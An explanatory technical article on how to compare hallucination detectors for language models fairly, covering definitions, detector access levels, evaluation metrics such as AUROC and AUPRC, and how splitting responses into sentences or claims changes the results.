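# How to compare hallucination detectors for language models fairly

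## What hallucination detectors do and how their accuracy is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. No step of this procedure checks the text against the world, and models regularly produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or go beyond their source material. A hallucination detector takes all or part of a response and returns a score for how likely it is to be hallucinated. A system can use this score to hold back a doubtful answer or mark doubtful sentences for a human reader.

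There are many hallucination detectors, and their accuracy varies. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty estimators, which are often used as detectors, on four datasets and three models. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and varied between settings. Anyone choosing a detector therefore has to compare several. A published accuracy figure is a poor guide unless the reader knows what counted as a hallucination, what information the detector could use, which piece of text it scored and which measure produced the figure.

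### False statements and unsupported statements

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. This definition combines tests of factuality (whether the statement is true) and faithfulness (whether a given source, such as an article to summarise or a set of retrieved documents, supports it).

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, give an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful to its source. The source text says Google was founded in 2001, and the model correctly answers 1998. Repeating 2001 would have been faithful but false. Other errors are both false and unfaithful. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it.

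Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, set out one scheme that covers tests of both faithfulness and factuality. A statement is supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a body of evidence E, which can be a supplied source, retrieved text, or the state of world knowledge at a given time. The two tests differ only in the choice of E.

Researchers disagree about how to treat the undetermined statements. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, count a response as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false, so a claim of unknown status doesn't count against it. The annotators of RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses to supplied documents, marked unsupported passages as well as contradicted ones. Agnimo and colleagues use that dataset and count a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked passage, even one that is true.

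The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed over time. Liu and colleagues trace it from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation, where it meant content the document didn't support, to the present, where it often means any fluent falsehood. They imagine a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination, while one on open-domain question answering might not. They propose that every benchmark (a test set with known labels) specify its reference world, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Whoever writes the rule would still decide whether the Holmes answer is a hallucination, but the rule would be stated explicitly.

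*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and treats factuality as a separate matter. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is false, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition. The definition is attractive because judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, whereas training data is in principle a fixed reference. In practice few outsiders can inspect that data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. There is a good reason to keep the broader definition, which is that a reader deciding whether to believe the answer needs "Tokyo" to count as an error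 whatever its cause.

### What a detector can read

Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detectors, distinguishes three levels. Black-box detectors use only text. Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. White-box detectors use the model's internal activations as well, mainly its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

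SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is the best-known black-box detector. It is based on the idea that a model that knows a topic will give much the same facts each time, while invented facts will vary. The method draws 20 more responses to the same prompt, with the randomness turned up, and compares each sentence of the original response with each of these samples. A sentence gets a high risk score if the samples contradict it. One of the five comparison methods in the paper uses an entailment model.

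An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), that it contradicts it, or that it does neither (neutral). *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses three formulas to turn these probabilities into a single score: the entailment probability, one minus the contradiction probability, and entailment divided by entailment plus contradiction, which drops the neutral class. Suppose a sampled response never mentions the claim under test, and the model returns 0.10 for entailment, 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The three formulas give 0.10, 0.95 and 0.67, so the same response can make the claim look almost certainly wrong, almost certainly right, or somewhere in between. SelfCheckGPT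 uses one minus the third score as a measure of risk, which is 0.33 in this example.

Semantic entropy is a gray-box detector that uses entailment to group answers by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The entailment model must also see the question to treat "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as equivalent, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. The method then adds up the token-based probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(g) log P(g), where P(g) is the probability of group g. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If these two groups had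 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy would be 0.67, compared with 0 if all ten answers agreed.

However, agreement is only indirect evidence of truth. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they say their method does not help with a mistake the model makes every time. SelfCheckGPT has the same limitation. Across six open models, Hajji and colleagues found that methods based on sampling, such as semantic entropy, worked on errors of world knowledge but generally failed on faithfulness errors, where an answer contradicted or went beyond its source. This is probably because a model can ignore its source consistently.

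SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, is an example of a white-box detector. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a probe, a small neural network that takes a language model's activations for a statement and classifies the statement as true or false. The probe has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained versions on five layers of the language model, each time using statements about five topics, and tested them on a topic left out of training. Unlike SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, a probe of this kind must be trained on labelled examples.

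The boundaries between the levels are not firm. Farquhar and colleagues also offer a version of semantic entropy that counts the answers in each group and ignores their probabilities. This version is black-box because it needs only text, and it performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities. Agnimo and colleagues, like Belikova and Rykov, use only two levels and classify token-probability methods as white-box, so an average for "white-box detectors" can cover quite different methods in different papers.

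The activations also don't have to come from the model that wrote the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes on one model and applied them to other models' answers. Each probe generally did best on its own model's answers, but for a given set of answers, the best probe was usually the one trained on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, regardless of which model wrote them. Token probabilities transferred poorly in an older experiment. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages with average token probabilities from LLaMA-30B instead of GPT-3's own, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.57 to 0.22.

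### Splitting, scoring and combining

A long answer can be right in nine places and wrong in the tenth, and one number for the whole will not locate the error. Many detectors therefore work in three steps, for which Bouchard and colleagues supply a notation:

- Decomposition, δ, splits a response y into units: δ(y) = {s₁, …, sₙ}. A unit is a sentence or a claim, meaning a short statement that can stand and be checked by itself.
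- A unit scorer, c, gives each unit a number between 0 and 1 in the light of some evidence E, such as the sampled responses. A higher c(s; E) means that the unit is more likely to be correct.
- Aggregation, A, turns the unit scores into one score for the response: A(c(s₁; E), …, c(sₙ; E)).

The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT fits this form. Here δ splits the text into sentences, c is one minus the average contradiction score over the sampled responses, and A is the plain average of the sentence scores. If three sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the response scores 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the third sentence but passes the response as a whole. The notation is useful for comparisons because an experimenter can change one component and hold the other two fixed.

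Some detectors skip these steps and score the whole answer at once. The standard linear probe in Mrykhin and Malykh's experiments computes the probability that the whole answer is hallucinated as σ(w·h), where h is the hidden state of a single token and w is a set of learned weights. *Grounding Probes* (2026) first averages the hidden states of all response tokens, then does a similar calculation. Semantic entropy, in its basic form for short answers, also scores the answer as a whole.

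In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token while the model is still writing. They look for invented names, dates and citations, and score each one by its highest-scoring token. They avoid claims because a detector has to wait for a full sentence before it can extract one, and the rewritten claim no longer lines up with the original tokens.

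A whole-response probe can be made to fit the notation if δ returns the response as a single unit and A does nothing. This is correct but useless for an experiment, because two of the three parts then have no alternatives to try. It also obscures an asymmetry that Belikova and Rykov point out. Scores for small units can usually be combined into a score for the response, but no calculation recovers verdicts on single claims from one verdict on the whole. A probe and a claim-level detector therefore have to be compared at the response level, where the claim-level detector gets no credit for locating the error.

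### AUROC and the other measures

Testing a detector requires correctness labels, which are judgments by a person or an automatic grader of whether each item is correct or hallucinated. Most papers then report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinated items that the detector catches against the share of correct items that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that the detector gives a random hallucinated item a higher risk score than a random correct one.

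AUROC can be calculated by pairing each hallucinated item with each correct one and finding the share of pairs in which the hallucinated item has the higher risk score. Suppose three hallucinated items have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correct items have 0.5 and 0.2. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The items at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than both correct ones, so four pairs are in the right order. The item at 0.3 scores higher than the one at 0.2 but not the one at 0.5, which adds one more. Five of six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.5.

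Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, so it rated a wrong answer as riskier than a right one in about 79 of 100 random pairs. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two question datasets and tested it on a third, the AUROCs were 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. AUROC alone does not make a comparison fair. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured 0.87 for their linear probe and 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, but the probe had been trained on the same kind of labels used in the test, while semantic entropy was not trained on any.

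AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a user who has to act on them needs a threshold. Three other measures describe a detector's accuracy at a given threshold. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, and recall (R) is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and suits someone who wants a single figure for one threshold and cares about both false alarms and missed hallucinations.

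AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarizes precision over all levels of recall. It reflects the share of flagged items that are actually hallucinated as the detector flags more items, starting with the riskiest. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of hallucinated items in the test set. A detector that gives every item the same score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate. The five items above show how the measures respond to two changes that don't affect the order of the scores.

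| Measure | Original five items | All risk scores halved | Each correct item repeated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC (as average precision) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Precision, threshold 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Recall, threshold 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| F1, threshold 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The last column shows the same detector on a test set with an error rate of 13 percent instead of 60. Its precision falls sharply, but its AUROC doesn't change. AUPRC can also change depending on which class is called positive. Of the 1,908 GPT-3 sentences that Manakul and colleagues labelled, 73 percent contained an error. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUPRC of 92.5 (out of 100) for finding the faulty sentences and 66.1 for finding the accurate ones. Chance would score 73.0 and 27.0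 respectively, so the second result is the larger gain over chance.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues against the common belief that, as a general rule, AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC when one class is rare. It also argues that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where the positive class is more common. AUPRC is still informative about the workload a detector creates, provided that the base rate is reported alongside it.

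Calibration, unlike ranking, concerns whether scores match how often claims are correct. If a detector is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred claims it scores at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error groups items into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct items, weighting bins by size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the label (1 for correct, 0 for hallucinated), so bad ranking and bad calibration both raise it. Halving all the risks in the example left AUROC unchanged but raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.32. Calibration matters if the score will be read as a probability, but not if the detector is only used to pick out the riskiest tenth of a set of answers for checking.

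As papers commonly use them, all these measures need a yes-or-no label, but long answers are rarely all right or all wrong. Agnimo and colleagues had to apply a cut-off to a graded quality score before computing AUROC for long answers. Correlation needs no cut-off because it measures whether detector scores and graded quality rise together. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely they follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank order. Manakul and colleagues averaged the human labels over the sentences of each passage and found a Pearson correlation of 0.74 for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT.

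The prediction-rejection ratio, which Agnimo and colleagues also report, works with graded labels too and most closely matches how detectors are used in practice. It is based on the average quality of the answers that remain as a system discards the most doubtful ones first. The ratio is the gain in this average over random discarding, divided by the gain that a perfect ordering would bring. A value of 1 matches the perfect ordering, and a negative value means that random discarding would have been better.

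## Splitting a response into sentences or claims

Decomposition, the first of a detector's three steps, determines how many items the detector scores and how many of them count as wrong.

### Sentences, claims and factoids

Splitting a response into sentences takes the least computation. Bouchard and colleagues do it with spaCy, a text-processing library, and need no language model. Each unit is an exact piece of the response, so a system can highlight a doubtful sentence in the response itself. However, one sentence can contain several statements, some true and some false.

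Claim extraction uses a language model, which need not be the one that wrote the response. Researchers prompt the model to list the separate facts in a passage, usually after showing it a few worked examples. The model has to rewrite the text as well as split it, because each claim needs its own subject and a name in place of "she" or "it". Bouchard and colleagues got about five claims per sentence this way, or roughly 25 per response.

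Factoids are coarser. Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model to list the "specific factual propositions" in a paragraph, without asking for the smallest possible ones. Twenty-one short biographies by GPT-4 yielded 150 factoids, 45 of them wrong. That is one factoid per 62 characters or so, about ten words. The researchers agreed with all 21 of the model's decompositions, though this is a small sample.

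### One error, several scores

Consider this response: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry and died in Paris in 1934." Only the place of death is wrong (she died in Passy, in the French Alps). The response contains six single-fact claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics.
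4. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry.
5. Marie Curie died in Paris.
6. Marie Curie died in 1934.

A verifier is a model or person that judges whether a unit is true or supported. Even if the verifier never makes a mistake, the share of correct units still depends on how the response is split into units, as the following table shows.

| Decomposition | Units | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
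| Whole response | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sentences | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One claim each for birth, prizes and death | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Six single-fact claims | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| The six, plus "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| The six, plus "Marie Curie was born", "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Marie Curie died" | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| The six, without the place of death | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

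Two methods that share a verifier can therefore report different accuracy for the same text. The decomposition sets the denominator and can also change the numerator by repeating or omitting an error. Belikova and Rykov conclude that claim-level results from different decomposition policies aren't directly interchangeable, even when the verification metrics are similar.

The choice of unit also changes the base rate of hallucination, which affects precision and AUPRC. In the example, one in six claims is hallucinated but one in two sentences is, because a single false claim makes the whole sentence false. If each claim were independently correct with probability 0.8, a sentence with five claims would be fully correct with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows the gap between claims and sentences, but it remains large. In the experiments of Bouchard and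 colleagues, 72 percent of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, compared with 46 percent of the sentences.

### FActScore and the claim-level approach

The claim-level approach to long answers became widely known through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, although researchers had scored summaries by small units of content since at least 2004. FActScore measures the accuracy of language models rather than of detectors, but many detectors and graders have borrowed its procedure. For a response y with a list of atomic facts A_y and a knowledge source C, the score is

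f(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ 1[a is supported by C],

where the sum runs over the facts a in A_y, and the bracket is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, leaving out refusals.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke each sentence into facts, and human annotators revised the list. A second group of annotators then checked the facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. This mixing was the main argument for scoring facts instead of sentences, because a strict sentence-level score would treat a sentence with one error like a sentence with five.

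The scores were 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, 58.3 for ChatGPT and 71.5 for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. They depend on whether the denominator includes facts that annotators labeled Irrelevant, either because the fact had nothing to do with the prompt or because it elaborated on an earlier unsupported fact. If a biography wrongly credits someone with a role in a television series, the further claim that the series is a TV show is Irrelevant. The published label shares reproduce the scores only if these facts are included. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score to 85.4 percent and InstructGPT's to 49.5.

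The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. The score also doesn't account for what a response leaves out, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

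Human checking cost $4 per response, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It takes InstructGPT's facts without revision and uses a language model to judge each one, usually with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, even though people drew the boundaries between facts differently. The human experts had split 18 percent of InstructGPT's facts and merged 34 percent. Such differences can cancel out in an average over many biographies, but not when a detector has to identify which claim is false.

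### What makes a good decomposition

Researchers use different names for the criteria, but they largely agree on what a good set of claims should look like:

- Atomicity: each claim contains one piece of information. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two.
- Standing alone, or decontextualisation: a reader can understand the claim without the rest of the response. "She died in Paris" fails this test.
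- Coverage, or completeness: the claims together include everything the response asserts. Leaving out the place of death would hide the only error.
- Coherence: the response really makes each claim. An extractor that writes "Marie Curie died in Passy" has corrected the response instead of decomposing it.
- Uniqueness: no claim repeats another.
- Verifiability: evidence could show the claim to be true or false. "Marie Curie was an inspiring figure" doesn't qualify.

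Researchers usually use verifiability to filter claims. Bouchard and colleagues, for example, have a language model classify claims as objective or subjective and keep only the objective ones. They keep all sentences because a sentence often contains both kinds. Their claim-level and sentence-level figures therefore differ both in the size of the unit and in whether they include subjective claims.

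A claim that contains only one fact may be too ambiguous to stand alone, but adding context to identify its subject also adds facts that could be wrong. "Curie died in Paris" is true of Pierre Curie, so a verifier might accept it even when the claim is about his wife, Marie. "Marie Curie, the Warsaw-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes, died in Paris" identifies the right person, but an error in any of the added details would also make the claim false. For this reason, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue in *Molecular Facts* that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit. They propose "molecular" facts, which add only as much information as they need to stand alone. They found that molecular facts balanced brevity and accurate verification well in ambiguous cases.

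Losing context matters more for some texts than others. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their ChatGPT-based verifier and traced only 7 percent to facts that depended on context, compared with 70 percent to retrieved passages that held no direct evidence. But they were checking biographies, which are mostly about one person, and they searched only that person's Wikipedia page. An isolated claim is easier to misread when it comes from a text that moves between several people or events.

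More recent work tests these criteria directly. *TriQua* (2026) keeps facts with their qualifiers and automatically checks whether the source text entails each claim and whether the claim stands alone. Its comparison also found a decomposer adding background that the source text didn't contain, which is the opposite of losing context. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), experts who didn't know which method had produced the claims rated decompositions of 429 sentences from 25 responses. A decomposer built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about as complete as the alternatives, which included a 405-billion-parameter model, and scored well on the other criteria. Good decomposition may therefore not require a very large model, although 25 responses are too few to be sure.

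### Changing only the decomposer

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the choice of decomposer matters by comparing seven set-ups that differ only in the decomposer. All seven use the same verifier and the same biographies, which Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, 500 from each.

Five of these prompted a language model with instructions and worked examples. For one, Wanner and colleagues split the examples by hand, guided by Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so that each claim stated either a property of one thing or a relation between two. A sixth added a grammatical analysis of the sentence to the prompt. The seventh used PredPatt, a program that extracts fragments from a grammatical analysis, and a language model then turned the fragments into sentences.

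| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Claims the source sentence supports (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-inspired examples | 43.5 | 96.0 | 33.0 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2 | 35.3 |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5 | 35.3 |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97.2 | 34.9 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1 | 33.0 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9 | 33.8 |
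| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0 | 24.1 |

Seven ways of splitting the same biographies into claims gave scores from 24.1 to 35.3 percent. Most of this range comes from PredPatt, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other six scores lie within 2.3 points of each other. The number of claims does not reliably predict the score. The Russell-inspired examples produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet both gave 33.0 percent. Finer splitting changes the score only if it increases the numbers of true and false claims by different proportions.

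However, averages over 12 models hide larger effects on individual models. For GPT-4's biographies, the score was 51.1 with the Russell-inspired examples and 56.1 with the prompt from Chen and colleagues. The choice of decomposer could also change the ranking of the models. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT by 3.3 points with the FActScore prompt but lost by 0.4 with the WiCE prompt. GPT-4 came first with every set-up except PredPatt, where it came third.

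Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that the language model isn't penalized for claims the decomposer made up. This usually raised the scores but barely reduced the differences between set-ups. Scores ranged from 24.1 to 35.3 before deletion and from 27.6 to 38.0 after, so the gap between the highest and lowest shrank by less than one point. Unfaithful claims therefore explain only part of the disagreement between decomposers.

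Wanner and colleagues also propose DecompScore, a measure of decomposition quality. It is the average number of claims per passage that the original sentences support. The Russell-inspired examples scored highest, at 42.3, and the WiCE prompt scored lowest, at 20.0. Missing claims lower the score, but invented claims don't change it, and restating facts can raise it. They found such restatement with the FActScore prompt, where claims often repeated earlier ones with one more detail added. DecompScore is therefore useful only alongside checks for invented and repeated claims.

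*DecMetrics* (2025) makes the related point that an extractor can turn a false statement into a true claim. Checking the claims against an encyclopedia can't reveal this error, because the altered claim is true, so the claims have to be compared with the response. *CREDENCE* (2026) does this and adds a repair step that can follow any decomposer.

### The best level of detail depends on the verifier

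*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) tested whether smaller claims are always easier to check, which would make the best decomposer the one that splits most finely. The paper defines the atomicity of a claim as log₂ of the number of facts it contains, so a higher value means a coarser claim. In the Marie Curie example, each of the six claims contains one fact and has atomicity 0. The first sentence contains two facts and has atomicity 1, while the second contains four and has atomicity 2.

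They started with the human-revised facts from FActScore's ChatGPT and PerplexityAI biographies, and repeatedly merged them in pairs to build claims of 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. A merged claim counted as true only if every fact in it was true. They also split single facts into smaller pieces, some of them trivial, such as "String exists" (*The String* is a book of poetry), and assigned these pieces an atomicity of −1. Each verifier combined one of three language models with one of three kinds of prompt, which included retrieved passages, worked examples, or neither.

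The main measure was the verifier's confidence, |P(True) − P(False)|, the gap between the probabilities it gives to the two verdicts. With retrieved passages, confidence peaked at atomicity 0 (one fact) for Llama 3 8B, at 1 for an instruction-tuned Llama 7B, and at 2 (four facts) for a T5 model trained on FActScore data. The effect of the decomposer therefore depends on the verifier (an interaction), so an experiment with one verifier can't establish which decomposer is best in general.

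A verifier's confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across the conditions tested, but a verifier can also become more confident in wrong answers. This happened when Lu and colleagues used confidence to train a decomposer, a small network with 4.73 million parameters that decides, for each claim, whether to ask a language model to split it in two. They rewarded the network when splitting raised the verifier's confidence. For a verifier that worked best on claims with four facts, the network left a two-sentence passage about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini as two units, while the fixed prompts split it into 7, 8 and 11 claims.

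On claims with two or four facts, the trained decomposer raised confidence by 0.07 on average compared with four fixed prompts. It raised accuracy by 0.12, but this figure covers only claims from PerplexityAI. Accuracy often fell on ChatGPT's claims. For example, on claims with four facts and with a verifier that used retrieval, it was 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the FActScore prompt. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the verifier, which they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex and less well-sourced claims.

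The scoring rule may also affect the results. A claim passes only if the verifier accepts every piece of it, so a decomposer that leads to fewer "false" verdicts will raise accuracy where most claims are true and lower it where most are false. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, all four fixed prompts had an accuracy of exactly 0.835 with the worked-example verifier. The most likely explanation is that each prompt led the verifier to reject every claim, and that 83.5 percent of the claims were false. If so, their high accuracy there is little evidence of how well they decomposed the text. The evidence that different verifiers work best with different units is therefore stronger than the evidence that this training method improves accuracy.

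*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also trains a decomposer to suit its verifier. According to *CREDENCE*, the method improves macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the verdict classes) by up to 6.24 points. Such gains come from the decomposer and verifier together, so a decomposer tuned to one verifier may lose its advantage with another. Later experiments separate their effects by testing different combinations of decomposers and verifiers or by supplying perfect sub-claim labels.

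### The case for and against finer units

The best reason to split a response into claims is to locate errors more precisely. In the Marie Curie example, a sentence-level detector can at best flag the whole second sentence, even though the two Nobel Prizes and the year of death are correct. A claim-level detector can flag just the place of death, so a system can delete or correct that claim and keep the rest. Using claims also allows partial credit and makes each check simpler. *CREDENCE* cites a 2023 study by Kamoi and colleagues in which finer decomposition improved verification with entailment models.

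This last advantage may shrink as verifiers improve. Lu and colleagues cite Hu, Long and Wang (2024), who found that decomposition helped weaker verifiers more than stronger ones. A strong verifier may be able to check a complex sentence without splitting it, so splitting would help less but still risk extraction errors.

Counting claims can also misrepresent how serious an error is. When Min and colleagues asked for a biography of John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes instead. A single sentence then produced four facts labelled Irrelevant, all because it described the wrong person. Splitting text into trivial claims can easily have the opposite effect and inflate the score, according to a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues that Lu and colleagues cite. A response that gets a minor date wrong can also have the same share of correct claims as one that recommends a dangerous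 dose of a drug.

Finer units also require more computation. Extracting claims takes an extra language model call per response, and every later step has more units to process. If a response has five sentences and 25 claims, comparing each unit with ten sampled responses takes 50 comparisons for sentences and 250 for claims. If the detector also splits each sampled response into as many units as the original and compares every original unit with every sampled one, the numbers rise to 250 and 6,250. Bouchard and colleagues left out this unit-by-unit comparison for claims because it required too much computation.

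Some scoring methods need larger units, whatever the budget. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues turn each factoid into questions and check whether the model answers them consistently. Bouchard and colleagues show why this can fail for very small claims, using the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer. The original sentence listed all five professions, so it can be tested with "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", which has one complete answer. A claim that is ideal for checking against an encyclopedia can therefore be too small for a detector that works by asking questions.

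## Scoring each unit

After splitting a response into sentences or claims, a detector scores each one using evidence, the E in c(s; E). This evidence can be a document, further responses from the same model, or the model's internal activations. Internal activations gave the highest accuracy in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

### Checking units against documents

Automated fact-checking usually involves identifying the claims, retrieving evidence and reaching a verdict, according to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026). *IUQ* (2026) gives a typical example, adapted from FActScore. The checker fetches the Wikipedia article on the response's topic and splits it into passages. It converts each passage and claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For each claim, it retrieves the passages with the most similar embeddings,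 and GPT-4o then labels the claim correct (scored 1) or incorrect (scored 0).

A unit's score depends on the source used to check it. LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, came with a proposal to check each fact using Google Search. *IUQ* uses only 50 of these prompts, all on subjects with their own Wikipedia entries, so that the checks are consistent and reproducible. Web search covers more subjects, but its results change over time.

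The score also depends on what the checker does when it finds no evidence. The checker in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) searches only Wikipedia and marks a claim as unsupported if it finds contradicting evidence or no supporting evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has separate verdicts for claims that are refuted, have too little evidence or have conflicting evidence. A true claim that Wikipedia omits would count as an error in the first scheme and as unresolved in the second.

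Checking against documents can expose an error that a model makes every time, but only if the search finds a suitable document. It also complicates comparisons, because many researchers use the same procedure to produce their correctness labels. A detector that uses the same Wikipedia article as the grader will share some of the grader's mistakes, and the comparison will count them as correct.

Consistency-based scoring needs no documents, but its evidence comes from the model being tested. *HalluPeer* (2026) similarly distinguishes detectors that rely on the model's own output from those that define hallucination relative to explicit evidence.

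### Why agreement is only indirect evidence

Comparing a model's sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model repeats in all of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models grow, self-consistent errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

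Tan and colleagues also tested detectors on two sets of answers from each of four models. Both sets had the same number of correct answers and the same number of errors, but the errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the set with inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the set with self-consistent errors.

This collapse follows largely from the definition. If every error has an entropy of 0, a correct answer can only tie with the errors or look riskier than they do. Suppose 80 percent of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0. Since a tie counts as half, AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A detector using token probabilities, which doesn't compare samples, also fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. This result is more informative because it shows that self-consistent errors are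 hard to detect by other means too.

Training a model to follow instructions may make the problem worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They took the tuned models' wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 and drew ten more answers to each of those questions. Of these errors, 68.4 percent came back unchanged. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51 on the tuned ones.

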